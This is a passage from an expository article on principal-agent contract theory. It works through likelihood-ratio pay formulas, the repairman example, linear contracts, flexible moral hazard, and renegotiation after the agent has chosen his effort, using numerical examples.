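A deeper difference between the formula and a verdict on the agent's guilt is that the formula can penalize a failure more when it is weaker evidence of shirking, whereas courts generally punish less readily when the evidence is weaker. In the earlier case where a shirker succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 instead of 1/3, so it is weaker evidence of shirking. Yet the agent receives 1 after a failure instead of 9. The multiplier μ rises from 2 to 8 because the principal needs a wider gap between the payments to create the same incentive with a weaker signal. Within one contract, stronger evidence of shirking means a larger penalty,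 but the penalty for the same failure can be larger in a contract where it is weaker evidence.

The penalty also depends on how unpleasant the work is. If the agent's disutility from hard work were 2 instead of 1, with the original success rates, he would get 49 after success and 4 after failure. Failure would be as strong a sign of shirking as before, but shirking would be more tempting, so the penalty would have to be bigger.

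### When effort can take any value

Most jobs allow more than two levels of effort. Let f(x, a) be the probability (or density) of outcome x when the agent chooses effort a, and let f_a(x, a) be the rate at which it changes as he works harder. To deter him from slightly reducing his effort, the principal can treat a as hard work and a − δ as shirking, where δ is small. Then 1 − 1/l(x) is approximately δ f_a/f, and once μ absorbs the constant δ, the formula becomes

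1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

This is the 1979 paper's version, for a risk-neutral principal. Statisticians call f_a/f the score. Stole notes in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) that it is the slope of the log-likelihood, which a statistician would use to estimate effort from x. The score is positive when effort slightly above a would make the result more likely, and negative when slightly lower effort would. If output is effort plus normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1, the score is x − a, the difference between output and its expected level.

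Holmström proved that μ is positive here too if more effort makes high output more likely. He notes that this is equivalent to the principal wanting the agent to work harder than he does under the given pay schedule. She does not induce more effort because the extra risk would cost her too much.

The derivation relies on a shortcut called the first-order approach. The agent has to prefer a to every other effort, but the calculation checks only that he gains nothing by changing his effort slightly. He might still gain by dropping to a much lower level, and then the contract given by the formula doesn't lead him to choose a. Mirrlees was the first to notice this. Holmström assumed the shortcut was valid and admitted that this assumption seemed very hard to justify except in specific problems.

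Rogerson proved in 1985 that the shortcut is valid if two conditions hold. The first is the monotone likelihood ratio property, under which a better result is always stronger evidence of effort. The second is that effort reduces the chance of falling below any given result at a diminishing rate. Hart and Holmstrom call these conditions very restrictive, and they knew of no case satisfying both in which output is effort plus luck or effort times luck. The shortcut can still work when the conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. With only two effort levels, the shortcut is unnecessary because there is only one deviation to check.

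### The machine repairman

Holmström works through one example in full in his 1979 paper. A repairman looks after a machine that earns the principal 1 per unit of time until it breaks down at time x. The breakdown time is exponentially distributed, with a mean equal to the repairman's effort a. His utility is twice the square root of his pay, minus a².

For the exponential distribution the score is (x − a)/a², and for this utility function 1/u′ is the square root of pay. The formula is therefore

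√s(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a²

The value of μ follows from the repairman's own choice. If he chooses effort e while the contract is designed for a, the average time to breakdown is e, and his expected utility is

2[λ + μ(e − a)/a²] − e²

An extra unit of effort raises the first part by 2μ/a² and raises his disutility of effort by 2e. His best choice is e = a only if 2μ/a² = 2a, so μ = a³. The square root of his pay is then λ + a(x − a). More effort requires pay to rise more steeply with x, which exposes him to more risk.

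The principal still has to decide how much effort to aim for. Holmstrom fixes λ instead of the repairman's outside option, and picks the effort that maximises her profit plus λ times the repairman's utility. The result is 4a³ + 2λa = 1. With λ = 1/2, effort is 1/2 and μ is 1/8, and the repairman receives

s(x) = (1/4 + x/2)²

The shortcut is safe in this example, although Rogerson's second condition fails for long running times. Under this contract, the repairman's expected utility from effort e is 1/2 + e − e², which has a single peak of 3/4 at e = 1/2. The example also shows what a positive μ means. At e = 1/2, the principal's profit would rise at a rate of 1/4 per unit of extra effort, but the repairman has no reason to work harder.

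With the same λ, full insurance would be a flat wage of 1/4. If the principal could contract on effort, she would combine this wage with an effort of 1, and the total that Holmström maximises would be 3/4 instead of 9/16. But the repairman's utility would then be 0 instead of 3/4. In his lecture, Holmström credits Jörgen Weibull with the warning that the flat wage found by setting μ to zero is usually the wage for an agent with a different outside option.

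The wage of 1/4 is still a fair benchmark here because it is exactly what the principal would pay for an effort of 1/2 if she could contract on it and left the repairman with the same utility of 3/4. This match depends on square-root utility. If the agent in the two-outcome example had logarithmic utility, with the first-best wage still 25 and hard work still reducing his utility by 1, he would receive about 41.2 after success and 3.4 after failure. Setting μ to zero would then give a flat wage of about 33.6, well above the 25 he would get if effort were in the contract.

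| Time to breakdown | Score | Pay | Share of repairmen whose machine has broken down by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 86% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.56 | 98% |

The score can't fall below −2, because even an immediate breakdown is only weak evidence of low effort, so pay never falls below 1/16. This example therefore needs no artificial floor on pay, a case Holmström describes as exceptional. If λ were below about 0.3, however, the formula would give a negative value for the square root of pay after a quick breakdown, and the principal would have to pay zero instead.

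Long running times can produce arbitrarily high scores, so bonuses have no upper limit. Holmström explains the small penalties by their benefit-cost ratio. Machines often break down quickly even when the repairman makes the required effort, so heavy penalties for quick breakdowns would expose him to a lot of risk for little incentive. Long running times are rare, so a large bonus for them costs the principal little on average.

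As a result, most repairmen receive less than the 1/4 they would get under full insurance. The average payment is 5/16, of which 1/16 compensates them for risk, but a few large bonuses raise that average, and the median repairman gets about 0.18. About 63% of repairmen have machines that break down before time 1/2 and so receive less than 1/4, even though they all put in exactly the effort the principal wanted.

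## When worse results do and do not mean lower pay (1981 to now)

Under Holmström's formula, pay rises with the likelihood ratio l(x), so it rises with output only where l(x) does. The repairman earns more the longer his machine runs, and the agent in the two-outcome example earns more after success than after failure. But if a worse result is weaker evidence of shirking than a better one, an agent earns more after the worse result.

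### When better results are better evidence

The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) rules this out. It requires l(x) to rise with x, so that higher output is always stronger evidence of high effort. With more than two levels of effort, this must hold for every pair. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the condition its standard interpretation. He calls one output more favourable than another if it leaves an observer more optimistic about effort, whatever the observer believed beforehand, and proves that MLRP holds exactly when every higher output is more favourable than every lower one. The normal, exponential and Poisson distributions all have the property when effort is their mean.

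Milgrom's definition leaves out an observer who is already certain, like the principal in the standard model, because no result can change his mind.

Pay may not rise with results even when hard work makes good results more likely. Suppose a salesman works in a market that is slow or busy with equal probability, whatever he does. He sells 1 or 2 machines in a slow market and 9 or 10 in a busy one. In either market, he reaches the higher figure 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% if he shirks. Hard work never lowers his chance of reaching a sales target, but the likelihood ratio is 1/3 for one or nine sales and 2 for two or ten. With the same preferences as the agent in the two-outcome example, he receives 30.25 for selling two machines and 9 for selling nine.

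Holmström describes a smooth version in which output is effort plus luck, and the density of luck has two humps, one for bad times and one for good. A high output can then show that times were good and that the agent therefore probably slacked. In Milgrom's own example, luck adds either 0 or 1 to profit, and the agent adds any effort from 0 to 0.9. A profit of 1.0 can only come from good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 shows an effort of 0.1, so it can make sense to pay the agent less for the larger profit.

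Such contracts are rare in practice, and the salesman example shows one reason. If he has sold nine machines, he can hide seven orders, report two sales and collect 30.25 instead of 9. Holmström credits Robert Innes's 1990 work with the point that if the agent can destroy output, only pay schedules that never fall as sales rise are relevant. The best such schedule pays the salesman 1 for one sale, 25 for either two or nine, and 36 for ten. The chance of selling either two or nine is the same whether he works or shirks, so those results bring neither a bonus nor a penalty. The average payment rises from 26 to 27 because the principal can no longer use all the information that sales provide about effort.

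### The fire and the deductible

When sabotage is impossible, the optimal contract can pay the agent more after a disaster than after an ordinary failure. In the earlier example, the project succeeds 80% of the time with hard work and 40% without. Suppose that one time in ten, whatever the agent does, a fire destroys the output and the workshop, and that the success rates in the other nine cases stay the same. The fire is the worst outcome for the principal, but it is equally likely under hard work and shirking, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

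| Outcome | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | l(x) | Pay if she can prove the fire | Pay if a fire looks like any other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72% | 36% | 2 | 30.9 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary failure | 18% | 54% | 1/3 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Fire | 10% | 10% | 1 | 25 | 9 |
| Average payment | | | | 26.11 | 26.56 |

If the principal can prove that there was a fire, the agent receives 25 after it, the same wage he would get if the contract could specify effort. After an ordinary failure he receives about 7.7, down from 9 before the fire entered the example. His effort now matters in only nine projects out of ten, so the gap between his pay for success and for failure has to be wider. He would still receive 25 after the fire if the workshop were worth a thousand times as much.

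If she cannot tell a fire from any other failure, she has to pay 9 after both. Being able to prove the fire saves her about 0.44 per project, but only if the agent cannot start fires. If he can, an agent who has failed would burn the workshop to raise his pay from 7.7 to 25. She therefore cannot pay more after a fire than after a failure, and the best contract is again the one in the last column.

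The general rule is the informativeness principle, which Holmstrom proved in 1979 and Steven Shavell partly proved independently. A signal lets the principal write a better contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what can be inferred from the outcome. In statistical terms, the signal doesn't help exactly when the outcome is a sufficient statistic for effort. The record of the fire helps because, once output is lost, it separates losses that are evidence about effort from those that aren't.

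Pay should not depend on a coin toss, because that would raise the principal's average payment without changing the agent's incentives. Suppose she tosses a coin after a failure and pays him 4 or 16 instead of 9. His utility from pay is then 2 or 4, which averages to the same 3, but her average payment after a failure rises to 10.

Even very weak evidence qualifies. Suppose a supervisor's hunch is unfavourable for 50% of hard workers and 52% of shirkers, independently of how the project turns out. Using it lowers the average payment in the original two-outcome example by about 0.003, because a risk-averse agent needs almost no extra pay to accept a very small gamble. A signal may still not be worth collecting, and a supervisor who charged 0.01 per hunch would not be worth hiring. Holmstrom adds that the principal can reduce this expense by looking for further information only after a bad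 enough outcome, which is a common arrangement. In the example, she has no reason to investigate fires on projects that succeeded.

An event outside the agent's control can still be informative about his effort. Holmstrom extends the repairman example by adding a component that the repairman cannot influence and that may also stop the machine. If the contract can depend on which part broke, he is paid more for any given running time when the outside component failed than when one of his own did. His pay still rises with running time after such a failure, because his own components lasted at least that long. If the outside component fails at once, there is no evidence about his effort either way, and the formula pays him the base wage.

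The principle also explains why information about other people can belong in an agent's contract. If every salesman in a region had a bad month, one salesman's bad month is weaker evidence about his effort. Holmström recommends such comparisons with reservations. Comparing colleagues with each other may lead them to stop cooperating or start colluding, and removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions.

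The insurance deductible is the most familiar penalty that does not depend on the size of the harm. Suppose a householder who locks up has a 5% chance of a burglary in a year and one who does not has a 10% chance, but burglars take the same kinds of things from either house. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2 whether they take a bicycle or everything the family owns. Holmstrom proved that here, if the insurer is risk neutral, the best policy has a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss in full, because the amount stolen adds nothing to the evidence the burglary gives about precautions. If precautions also limited the damage, as a safe does, a large loss would be stronger evidence of carelessness and the householder would normally bear more of it.

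The insurer knows that every policyholder under this contract locks their doors, but the one in twenty who are burgled still pay the deductible. In practice the contract needs one change, because the insurer often learns of a loss only if the policyholder reports it, and nobody reports a loss smaller than the deductible.

### When the agent can make a large cut in effort

When the agent has only one way to shirk, optimal pay rises with results exactly when the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) holds. With a range of efforts, the argument that pay rises with results relies on the first-order approach, which checks only small changes in effort. This approach can fail because the agent's expected utility may have two peaks, one at the effort the principal wants and a higher one near zero effort.

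Mirrlees's remedy was to add a constraint for each distant effort the agent might jump to, and there may be a great many of these. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, avoided the shortcut. They look for the cheapest way to get the agent to take a given action, and they show that if his utility from money is separate from his cost of effort, this is a convex programming problem, which standard methods solve reliably. They choose the agent's utility after each outcome instead of his pay, because this makes the constraints linear. The two-outcome example used the same method when it worked with the square roots of pay.

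Grossman and Hart used this more general method to show that MLRP alone does not guarantee rising pay. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, describe Grossman and Hart's counterexample, which has finitely many outcomes, as troubling. Pay can fail to rise with better results when the agent is tempted in two directions. Suppose a job can go badly, fairly or well, and the principal wants a steady pace because rushing wears out her machines.

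| Pace | Cost to the agent | Bad result | Fair result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Steady | 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Rushed | 1.5 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Pay in the cheapest contract for a steady pace | | 6.25 | 42.25 | 30.25 |

MLRP holds here, since a better result is always stronger evidence of a faster pace. But a large bonus for a good result would make the agent rush, so the principal pays most for a fair one. Pay still depends on evidence about the agent's pace, and a good result counts partly against him because it is twice as likely if he rushes as if he keeps a steady pace.

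Ke and Ryan prove that, under some technical assumptions, pay never falls as output rises if output can take any value in an interval. This holds even when the first-order approach fails. They also find that a single alternative effort is enough to determine the contract. The contract follows the two-effort formula, with this tempting alternative in place of shirking, so pay still depends on the likelihood ratio even though the calculus behind the 1979 derivation does not apply.

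Other economists asked when the shortcut is safe. Rogerson's two conditions from 1985 rule out even the normal distribution. Ian Jewitt's 1988 conditions cover many more cases, but Azevedo and Wolff point out that the conditions must hold at every level of output, which excludes a floor on pay. Without a floor, the principal can again use Mirrlees's ever harsher penalties, and many of the cases Jewitt's conditions cover have no best contract.

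Azevedo and Wolff keep the floor on pay but look at how good the agent's alternative is. In their main example, output is normally distributed around the agent's effort with a standard deviation of $20,000, and he has logarithmic utility, $50,000 of his own and pay that cannot fall below zero. In the first case, his alternative is worth no more to him than receiving nothing. Under the best contract, he is meant to produce $177,200 on average and is paid nothing for output below $113,100. If he makes the required effort, his output falls below that line only about 7 times in 10,000, but he would be equally well off making no effort. The first-order approach fails here because it does not account for his option of doing nothing.

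The first-order approach becomes valid once the agent's alternative is worth more than about $600. A better alternative forces the principal to offer a more generous contract, and the extra generosity is worth more to an agent who works than to one who gives up and produces almost nothing. The agent's payoff therefore rises faster at the intended effort than near zero effort. Azevedo and Wolff prove that under MLRP and a few other conditions the approach is always valid once the alternative is good enough. Their theorem does not give the threshold for a particular case, though the thresholds in their numerical examples are modest. The approach is thus safest for well-paid people with competing offers and most doubtful for workers without good alternatives.

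The result fails for some distributions with fat tails, such as Student's t, because extreme outputs are weak evidence of effort. With three degrees of freedom, the score (the measure of how strongly an output indicates slightly higher effort) is −1 for an output one unit below the mean and reaches its minimum of about −1.15 at 1.7 units below. At ten units below, it is back up to −0.39, compared with −10 for a normal distribution. Under the formula, the agent would therefore earn more after a catastrophe than after a mild disappointment. That is reasonable if he has worked, since catastrophes are then mostly bad luck. But an agent who gives up entirely produces catastrophic outputs most of the time, so this leniency makes giving up attractive.

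### Straight lines

The strongest reason to doubt that the formula describes real pay is that real pay is usually much simpler. Likelihood ratios differ between jobs, so the best contracts should vary widely in shape, yet firms in very different businesses pay a fixed amount per unit sold or produced. Holmström himself says that the basic model "cannot explain common incentive shapes" and that similar likelihood ratios cannot explain the universal use of piece rates.

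His explanation, from a 1987 paper with Milgrom, is that agents have more options than the basic model allows. A saleswoman who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target can watch her progress. If she has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, she gains by moving sales into the next month. With a constant commission, one more sale is always worth the same to her, so she gains nothing by moving sales between months.

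In the 1987 model, the agent makes one sale or none in each period and chooses his effort after seeing everything that has happened so far. His cost of effort is a sum of money, and he has exponential utility, which means that his attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much he has already earned. Every period then presents the principal with the same problem, and the best solution is the same base pay and the same bonus for a sale each time. Added up over the year, this makes pay a linear function of total sales. In the continuous version of the model, the best share of output for the agent is

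α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

where r measures his risk aversion, σ² is the variance of luck and c″ is the rate at which his marginal cost of effort rises. If r and c″ are both 1, he keeps half of any extra output when the variance is 1, and a fifth when it is 4.

Noisier results thus lead to weaker incentives here, whereas in the two-outcome example they led to a larger penalty. This is because the principal in that example insisted on hard work and paid whatever it cost, but here she can choose any level of effort and settles for less when effort becomes expensive to motivate.

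The linear contract does not resolve the main puzzle, because the agent still earns less in a year with few sales even though the principal knows that the agent worked at the same steady rate all year. It also keeps part of the evidential reading, since with normally distributed luck the score and the agent's gain or loss are both proportional to the difference between actual and expected output. It drops the finer details, including Mirrlees's ruinous penalties for extreme results. The linear result depends on special assumptions, above all exponential utility and a monetary cost of effort.

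In Gabriel Carroll's 2015 argument for linear contracts, the principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent, and she judges each contract by the least it could earn her. Suppose she knows of one action that produces 100 on average and costs a risk-neutral agent 10. If she gives him half of the output, this action is worth 40 to him, so he will switch to another only if his half would average at least 40. Her half would then average at least 40 too. Because they share the same output, whatever attracts him also benefits her. Holmström calls the paper especially elegant, though so far harder to apply than his own model with Milgrom. The explanation does not use the likelihood ratio, since this principal does not know how likely any output is under the actions she has not thought of. The agent's pay still falls when output does, including when the cause is bad luck.

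### Agents who choose the whole distribution

A recent line of work goes further and lets the agent choose any distribution of output he likes, at a cost. In Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, the cost changes smoothly with the distribution, and the agent's pay cannot fall below zero. They conclude that the best contract does not depend on how informative each output is. It reimburses the agent for his marginal cost of making that output a little more likely:

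u(w(x)) = c_μ(x) + m

Here w(x) is the agent's pay after output x, c_μ(x) is his marginal cost of shifting probability towards x when his output has distribution μ, and m is the same for every output.

Suppose the agent in the two-outcome project can choose any chance of success p from 40% upwards, at a cost of 6.25(p − 0.4)², so that 80% still costs him 1. His marginal cost at 80% is 5, so success has to be worth 5 more to him than failure. This gap comes entirely from his cost of effort, not from the likelihood ratio. If his alternative is still worth 4, he receives 36 after success and 1 after failure.

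With more than two outcomes, as in the example with partial and total failure, the classic principal has many contracts that would make the agent work, and she uses the likelihood ratios to find the cheapest. If the agent can shift probability freely between the two kinds of failure, only one pattern of rewards will lead him to produce the distribution she wants. She can then choose only the level of pay, so the likelihood ratios don't affect the pattern of rewards. If making a failure partial instead of total takes the agent almost no extra effort, the two bring almost the same pay, however strongly a total failure would suggest shirking in the classic model.

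In this model, pay rises with output even without the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), provided that better output distributions take the agent more effort. If a low output paid more than a high one, the agent would shift probability to the low output, earning more for less effort.

Agents whose behaviour the principal has predicted correctly still lose pay through bad luck. Georgiadis and colleagues solve a case in which output can be anything from 0 to 1 and, if the agent's utility from pay and disutility of effort take suitable forms, the principal wants him to produce only 0 or 1. If his utility is the square root of his pay and his disutility of effort is half the square of his chance of producing 1, the best contract leads him to choose a chance of about 58%. He receives 1/3 if he succeeds and nothing if he fails, so about 42% of the time he gets nothing after doing exactly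 what the principal wanted. The penalty now serves to keep him from moving probability towards a result that takes less effort, and it no longer resembles the decision of a principal weighing evidence.

Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that few agents have that much freedom. Their condition needs only local flexibility, meaning that the agent can make any small change to the principal's preferred distribution of results. How far their condition displaces Holmström's formula depends on which results the agent can make less likely by making others more likely. He cannot trade an ordinary failure for an accidental fire, so the informativeness principle still applies there. If he can shape the results himself, as a manager who chooses among projects often can, his costs are the better guide to pay.

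Two later papers add agents who differ in productivity and know more about it than the principal does. In one, *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) find that if riskier output distributions take more effort, the principal does best to offer a choice of output targets, each with a bonus for reaching it. Each agent picks a target and reaches it with certainty, even if he is risk averse, so nobody who does as the principal wants loses the bonus. This works only because these agents can remove all luck from their results. If riskier distributions take less effort, the best contracts in most of their examples pay a base amount and a bonus for the highest output, and some agents who did everything the principal wanted miss the bonus.

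Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studies contracts that differ in how steeply pay rises and in which outputs they reward in full, which she calls their power and range. Inside the range, pay is proportional to the effort needed to produce that output for certain. Outside it, the principal can pay less, because no agent who follows the contract produces those outputs. The principal may exclude some high outputs from the range of the contract meant for less productive agents, to keep more productive agents from choosing it. An agent who took that contract and produced one of the excluded outputs could be paid less for a better result, but in his case the result would prove that he had not followed the contract.

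## Why the principal is tempted to forgive (1988 and after)

Every contract described so far works only if the principal applies it as written. In many jobs, she has time to change her mind after the agent has done the work and before the result is known. A sharecropper finishes most of his work weeks before the harvest, and a manager's new product may take years to show a profit. During that wait, a principal who is sure that the agent worked hard can save money by replacing the contract.

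### The buy-out

In the two-outcome example, the agent has worked hard and holds the contract that pays 30.25 after success and 9 after failure. If the principal offers him a flat 25 instead, his utility from pay is still 5, and she saves the 1 she was paying him to bear risk. She no longer needs him to bear it, because his effort can no longer change. Economists call replacing a contract by mutual agreement renegotiation, and courts don't usually stop it.

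An agent who expects this offer will shirk. The principal still believes that he worked, so she offers him 25, and he ends up with a utility of 5 instead of 4. She pays 25 for a project that succeeds only 40% of the time, whereas the original contract would have paid a shirker 17.5 on average.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, compare the principal to a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would rather cancel the test, but pupils who foresee this don't study. An auditor who is certain that everyone complies has a similar reason to stop checking.

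### Why some agents have to shirk

Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, analyzed what a principal can achieve when she can make a new offer after the agent has chosen his effort but before the result arrives. She can't get him to work hard with certainty. If she were certain he had worked hard, she would insure him fully, and, expecting this, he would have no reason to work hard. A contract survives renegotiation only if she has enough doubt about his effort to leave the risk in place.

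The example shows how much doubt she needs. Suppose a share x of agents work hard, and the principal can't tell them from the rest. If she makes the risky pay safer, shirkers will want it too, so she has to pay them more to keep them from claiming that they worked. Let v be the utility from pay that she leaves a shirker. The cheapest way to give a hard worker his utility of 5 without tempting the shirker then costs 25 + (5 − v)², and the shirker costs v². Her average payment is

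x[25 + (5 − v)²] + (1 − x)v²

Under the original contract, v is 4. If a share x of agents work hard, raising v slightly saves the principal 2x per unit on them and costs her 8(1 − x) per unit on the shirkers. She leaves the contract alone only if 2x is no more than 8(1 − x), so at most 80% of agents can work hard.

If 90% of agents worked hard, the principal would gain by softening the terms. She could offer a choice between 27.56 after success and 16 after failure, or a flat 20.25, which would lower her average payment from 25 to 24.75. But a shirker would then get a utility of 4.5, more than the 4 that a hard worker gets after subtracting his effort, so the 90% would not have worked if they had expected this offer.

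The best contract that survives renegotiation lets the agent choose between a flat 16 and risky pay of 30.25 after success and 9 after failure. Agents who shirked take the flat wage, and agents who worked hard take the risky pay. Fudenberg and Tirole show that the principal doesn't need to offer both options at the start. She can sign every agent to the risky contract and offer the flat wage later, when shirkers will accept it.

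For a wide range of utility functions, the risky pay in this menu is exactly what she would have offered if she could commit herself, but she gets less hard work. If success is worth 50 more to her than failure, hard work is worth 20 to her and costs her an extra 10 in pay, so she gains 10 per project when everyone works hard. If only 80% work hard, she gains 8 per project on average.

The principal now starts with a 20% probability that an agent shirked, instead of zero. If she kept everyone on the risky contract, a failure would raise that probability to 43%. She would then be making an actual inference about effort, whereas Holmström's principal only pays "as if" she were making one.

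However, the agents' choices from the menu reveal who worked hard before the results come in. Everyone who took the flat 16 shirked, and everyone who kept the risky pay worked hard. The principal's doubt explains why she did not insure the agents earlier, but those who receive 9 after a failure are again people she knows worked hard.

Agents who don't care whether they work or shirk have no obvious reason to split 80 to 20. Fudenberg and Tirole explain the split by supposing that agents differ slightly in how unpleasant they find hard work, and that only they know by how much. The principal can then set the terms so that, without anyone choosing at random, roughly the four-fifths who mind hard work least prefer to work and the rest prefer to shirk.

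The principal can sometimes get more effort by paying every agent more than they could get elsewhere. With square-root utility, giving a shirker one more unit of utility costs more money the better paid he already is, while the saving from insuring hard workers stays the same, so she is less tempted to insure better-paid agents. If she raises every agent's net utility from 4 to 5, the share who can work hard rises from 80% to 83%. In the example, this is profitable only if success is worth over 625 more than failure. With logarithmic utility, raising pay this way is never profitable.

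When effort can take any value, agents' choices spread over a range, from the least effort they can get away with to more than the principal would choose if she could commit herself. She hesitates to insure agents at a given level of effort only if enough others worked less.

Fudenberg and Tirole thought executive pay looked consistent with the theory. Many executives could choose to turn an earned bonus into stock options, which replaces safe pay with risky pay. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had option plans, which let executives choose when to cash in, and only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. The theory also predicts that some executives' pay will not depend on how the firm does after they retire, even when that would be good evidence about their decisions. They called the fit between theory and practice a casual impression, and taxes or accounting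 rules could produce the same patterns.

### What the principal has seen, and who makes the offer

Hermalin and Katz (1991) showed in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* that renegotiation can make the parties better off if the principal can see the agent's effort but can't prove it in court. They contrasted this with the case in which she has no signal of effort before she renegotiates.

In the two-outcome example, suppose the principal and agent sign the usual contract, and she then sees whether he works. If he does, she offers him a flat 25 in place of the contract, and he accepts. If he shirks, she offers 16, which is what the contract is worth to a shirker. His net utility is 4 either way, so he is indifferent between working and shirking. She can make him strictly prefer to work by signing a riskier contract at the start, such as one that pays 31.36 after success and 6.76 after failure.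 Before subtracting the disutility of effort, this contract still gives a hard worker an expected utility of 5, but it gives a shirker only 3.8. She still pays a hard worker just 25, because the flat payment replaces the risky contract and he bears no risk.

She also can't cheat him by pretending she saw him shirk. If she offers a hard worker 16, he refuses and keeps the signed contract, which is worth 5 to him. A court only has to enforce payments that depend on the result, so it doesn't need to know what she saw. The contract still penalizes failure, but hard workers don't pay the penalty.

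Ma (1994), in *Renegotiation and Optimality in Agency Contracts*, returned to the case where the principal observes nothing about the agent's effort, but let the agent make the new offer. Because the agent knows how hard he worked, his offer can be evidence of his effort. Ma assumed that if only one level of effort is best for the agent under both the old contract and the one he proposes, the principal believes he chose it. Under this assumption, the parties end up with the second-best contract, as if renegotiation were impossible.

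Suppose the signed contract pays 31 after success and 6 after failure. It costs the principal 26 on average if the agent works and 16 if he shirks, and working is his best choice under it. After working, he proposes switching to the familiar 30.25 and 9. This costs her the same 26 if he worked, and he prefers it because it is less risky. Working is still a best choice for him under the new terms, so she believes he worked, and she accepts.

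If the agent asks for a flat 25 instead, the principal suspects that he shirked, since nobody works hard for a flat wage. A shirker would cost her only 16 under the signed contract, so she refuses, and an agent who did work hard still bears the remaining risk.

| Case | Who makes the new offer | What the principal has seen of the agent's effort | Agents who work hard | Average payment to a hard worker | Final pay of a hard worker who fails |
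|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No renegotiation | Nobody | Nothing | All | 26 | 9 |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | Principal | Nothing | At most 80% | 26 | 9 |
| Hermalin and Katz | Principal | His effort, without proof | All | 25 | 25 |
| Ma | Agent | Nothing | All | 26 | 9 |

Hermalin and Katz differ from Fudenberg and Tirole in what the principal has seen when she renegotiates. Ma has the agent make the offer instead of the principal, but his result also needs his assumption about her beliefs. Fudenberg and Tirole note that their conclusion still holds when the agent makes the offer, if the contract has to survive any belief the principal might reasonably form from his proposal. The outcome therefore depends on what she concludes when an agent asks for a safe wage. If she might not treat the request as evidence of shirking, an agent could shirk and then ask for one.

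Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, asked which result holds when there are several rounds of offers. If both sides know the number of rounds and the principal makes the offer in at least one, the outcome is the one Fudenberg and Tirole found. A hard worker can no longer prove he worked by not asking for insurance, because a shirker could also wait for the principal to offer it. Ma's result requires the agent to make every offer. Employers can usually make offers too, so Fudenberg and Tirole's version seems the better guide to most jobs.

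The principal does even worse if nobody knows when the result will arrive. Once an agent has chosen the risky pay from the menu, the principal knows he worked hard. If the result is still some way off, she again wants to insure him. Shirkers who expect this have more reason to choose the risky pay too. To discourage them, she has to expose hard workers to more risk than in the original menu, and fewer agents work hard.

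### Penalties that cost the principal something

Once the result is in, the temptation disappears if the penalty is a pay cut. After a failure the principal owes 9, and any change the agent would welcome would cost her money. After a success she would like to pay less than 30.25, but he won't agree. A pay cut transfers money from him to her, so she has no financial reason to forgive him.

Other penalties hurt the principal too. Suppose that instead of cutting the agent's pay, she pays him a flat 30.25 and threatens to dismiss him if the project fails. Dismissal would lower his utility by 2.5, which is just enough to make him work, and replacing him would cost her 3. If the project fails, she knows that he worked hard and that a replacement would do no better, so she would rather keep him. An agent who knows this shirks. The same problem arises when the threat is to close a plant or cut off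 a supplier. These penalties matter most where a floor on pay rules out large pay cuts.

*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen 2005) gives the example of a car loan. A bank lends a consumer 11 to buy a car that is worth 12 to him and only 7 to the bank. He can work, which brings in 15 at a cost of 5 in effort, or play, which brings in 8. He owes the bank 12, and it can take the car if he doesn't repay. If the bank is sure to take it, he works and repays, because that leaves him with 10 rather than 8.

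If the bank can settle after a default, it will accept 8 from the consumer, since that is more than it could get for the car. He keeps the car and ends up with 12, so he plays. The bank would lose 3 on the loan, so it refuses to lend. Charging more doesn't help, because a consumer who owes 30 will still settle for 8. Rasmusen concludes that renegotiation undermines any punishment that destroys value instead of transferring it between the parties.

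Lenders face the same problem with failing businesses. In a model by Dewatripont and Maskin, a bad project needs a dollar in each of two periods and returns, say, $1.50 at the end, so nobody would choose to fund it at the start. But once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar returns $1.50, so the lender provides it. Entrepreneurs with bad projects apply because they expect this. The Hungarian economist János Kornai had called the result a "soft budget constraint" and saw it as a characteristic weakness of centrally planned economies.

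Punishments can also hurt everyone involved in a repeated relationship. Members of a cartel may start a price war after sales fall, even though nobody cheated and they would all be better off skipping it.

### Ways of holding to the contract

A clause that forbids renegotiation does little by itself, since the two parties who signed it can agree to drop it. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest naming an outsider who collects a large sum if they change the contract. But the outsider gets nothing if the contract stays the same, so he gains by selling his permission to change it. In the two-outcome example, the principal saves 1 by replacing the contract, and she could offer him half of that to waive a penalty of 100. The scheme needs an outsider who would refuse the offer, and Dewatripont and Maskin expect that where commitment is valuable, some people will build a business on their reputation for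 integrity.

A contract can work better if it is physically hard to change. For example, a firm that buys insurance against bad years may have to cut jobs to show that a year really is bad. Once the cuts have convinced the insurer, both sides would gain by letting the firm hire again. But if rehiring were possible, firms in good years would have less to lose by pretending the year was bad. The arrangement holds if the firm can't change its employment for the rest of the contract, but then it also can't respond to anything it learns later.

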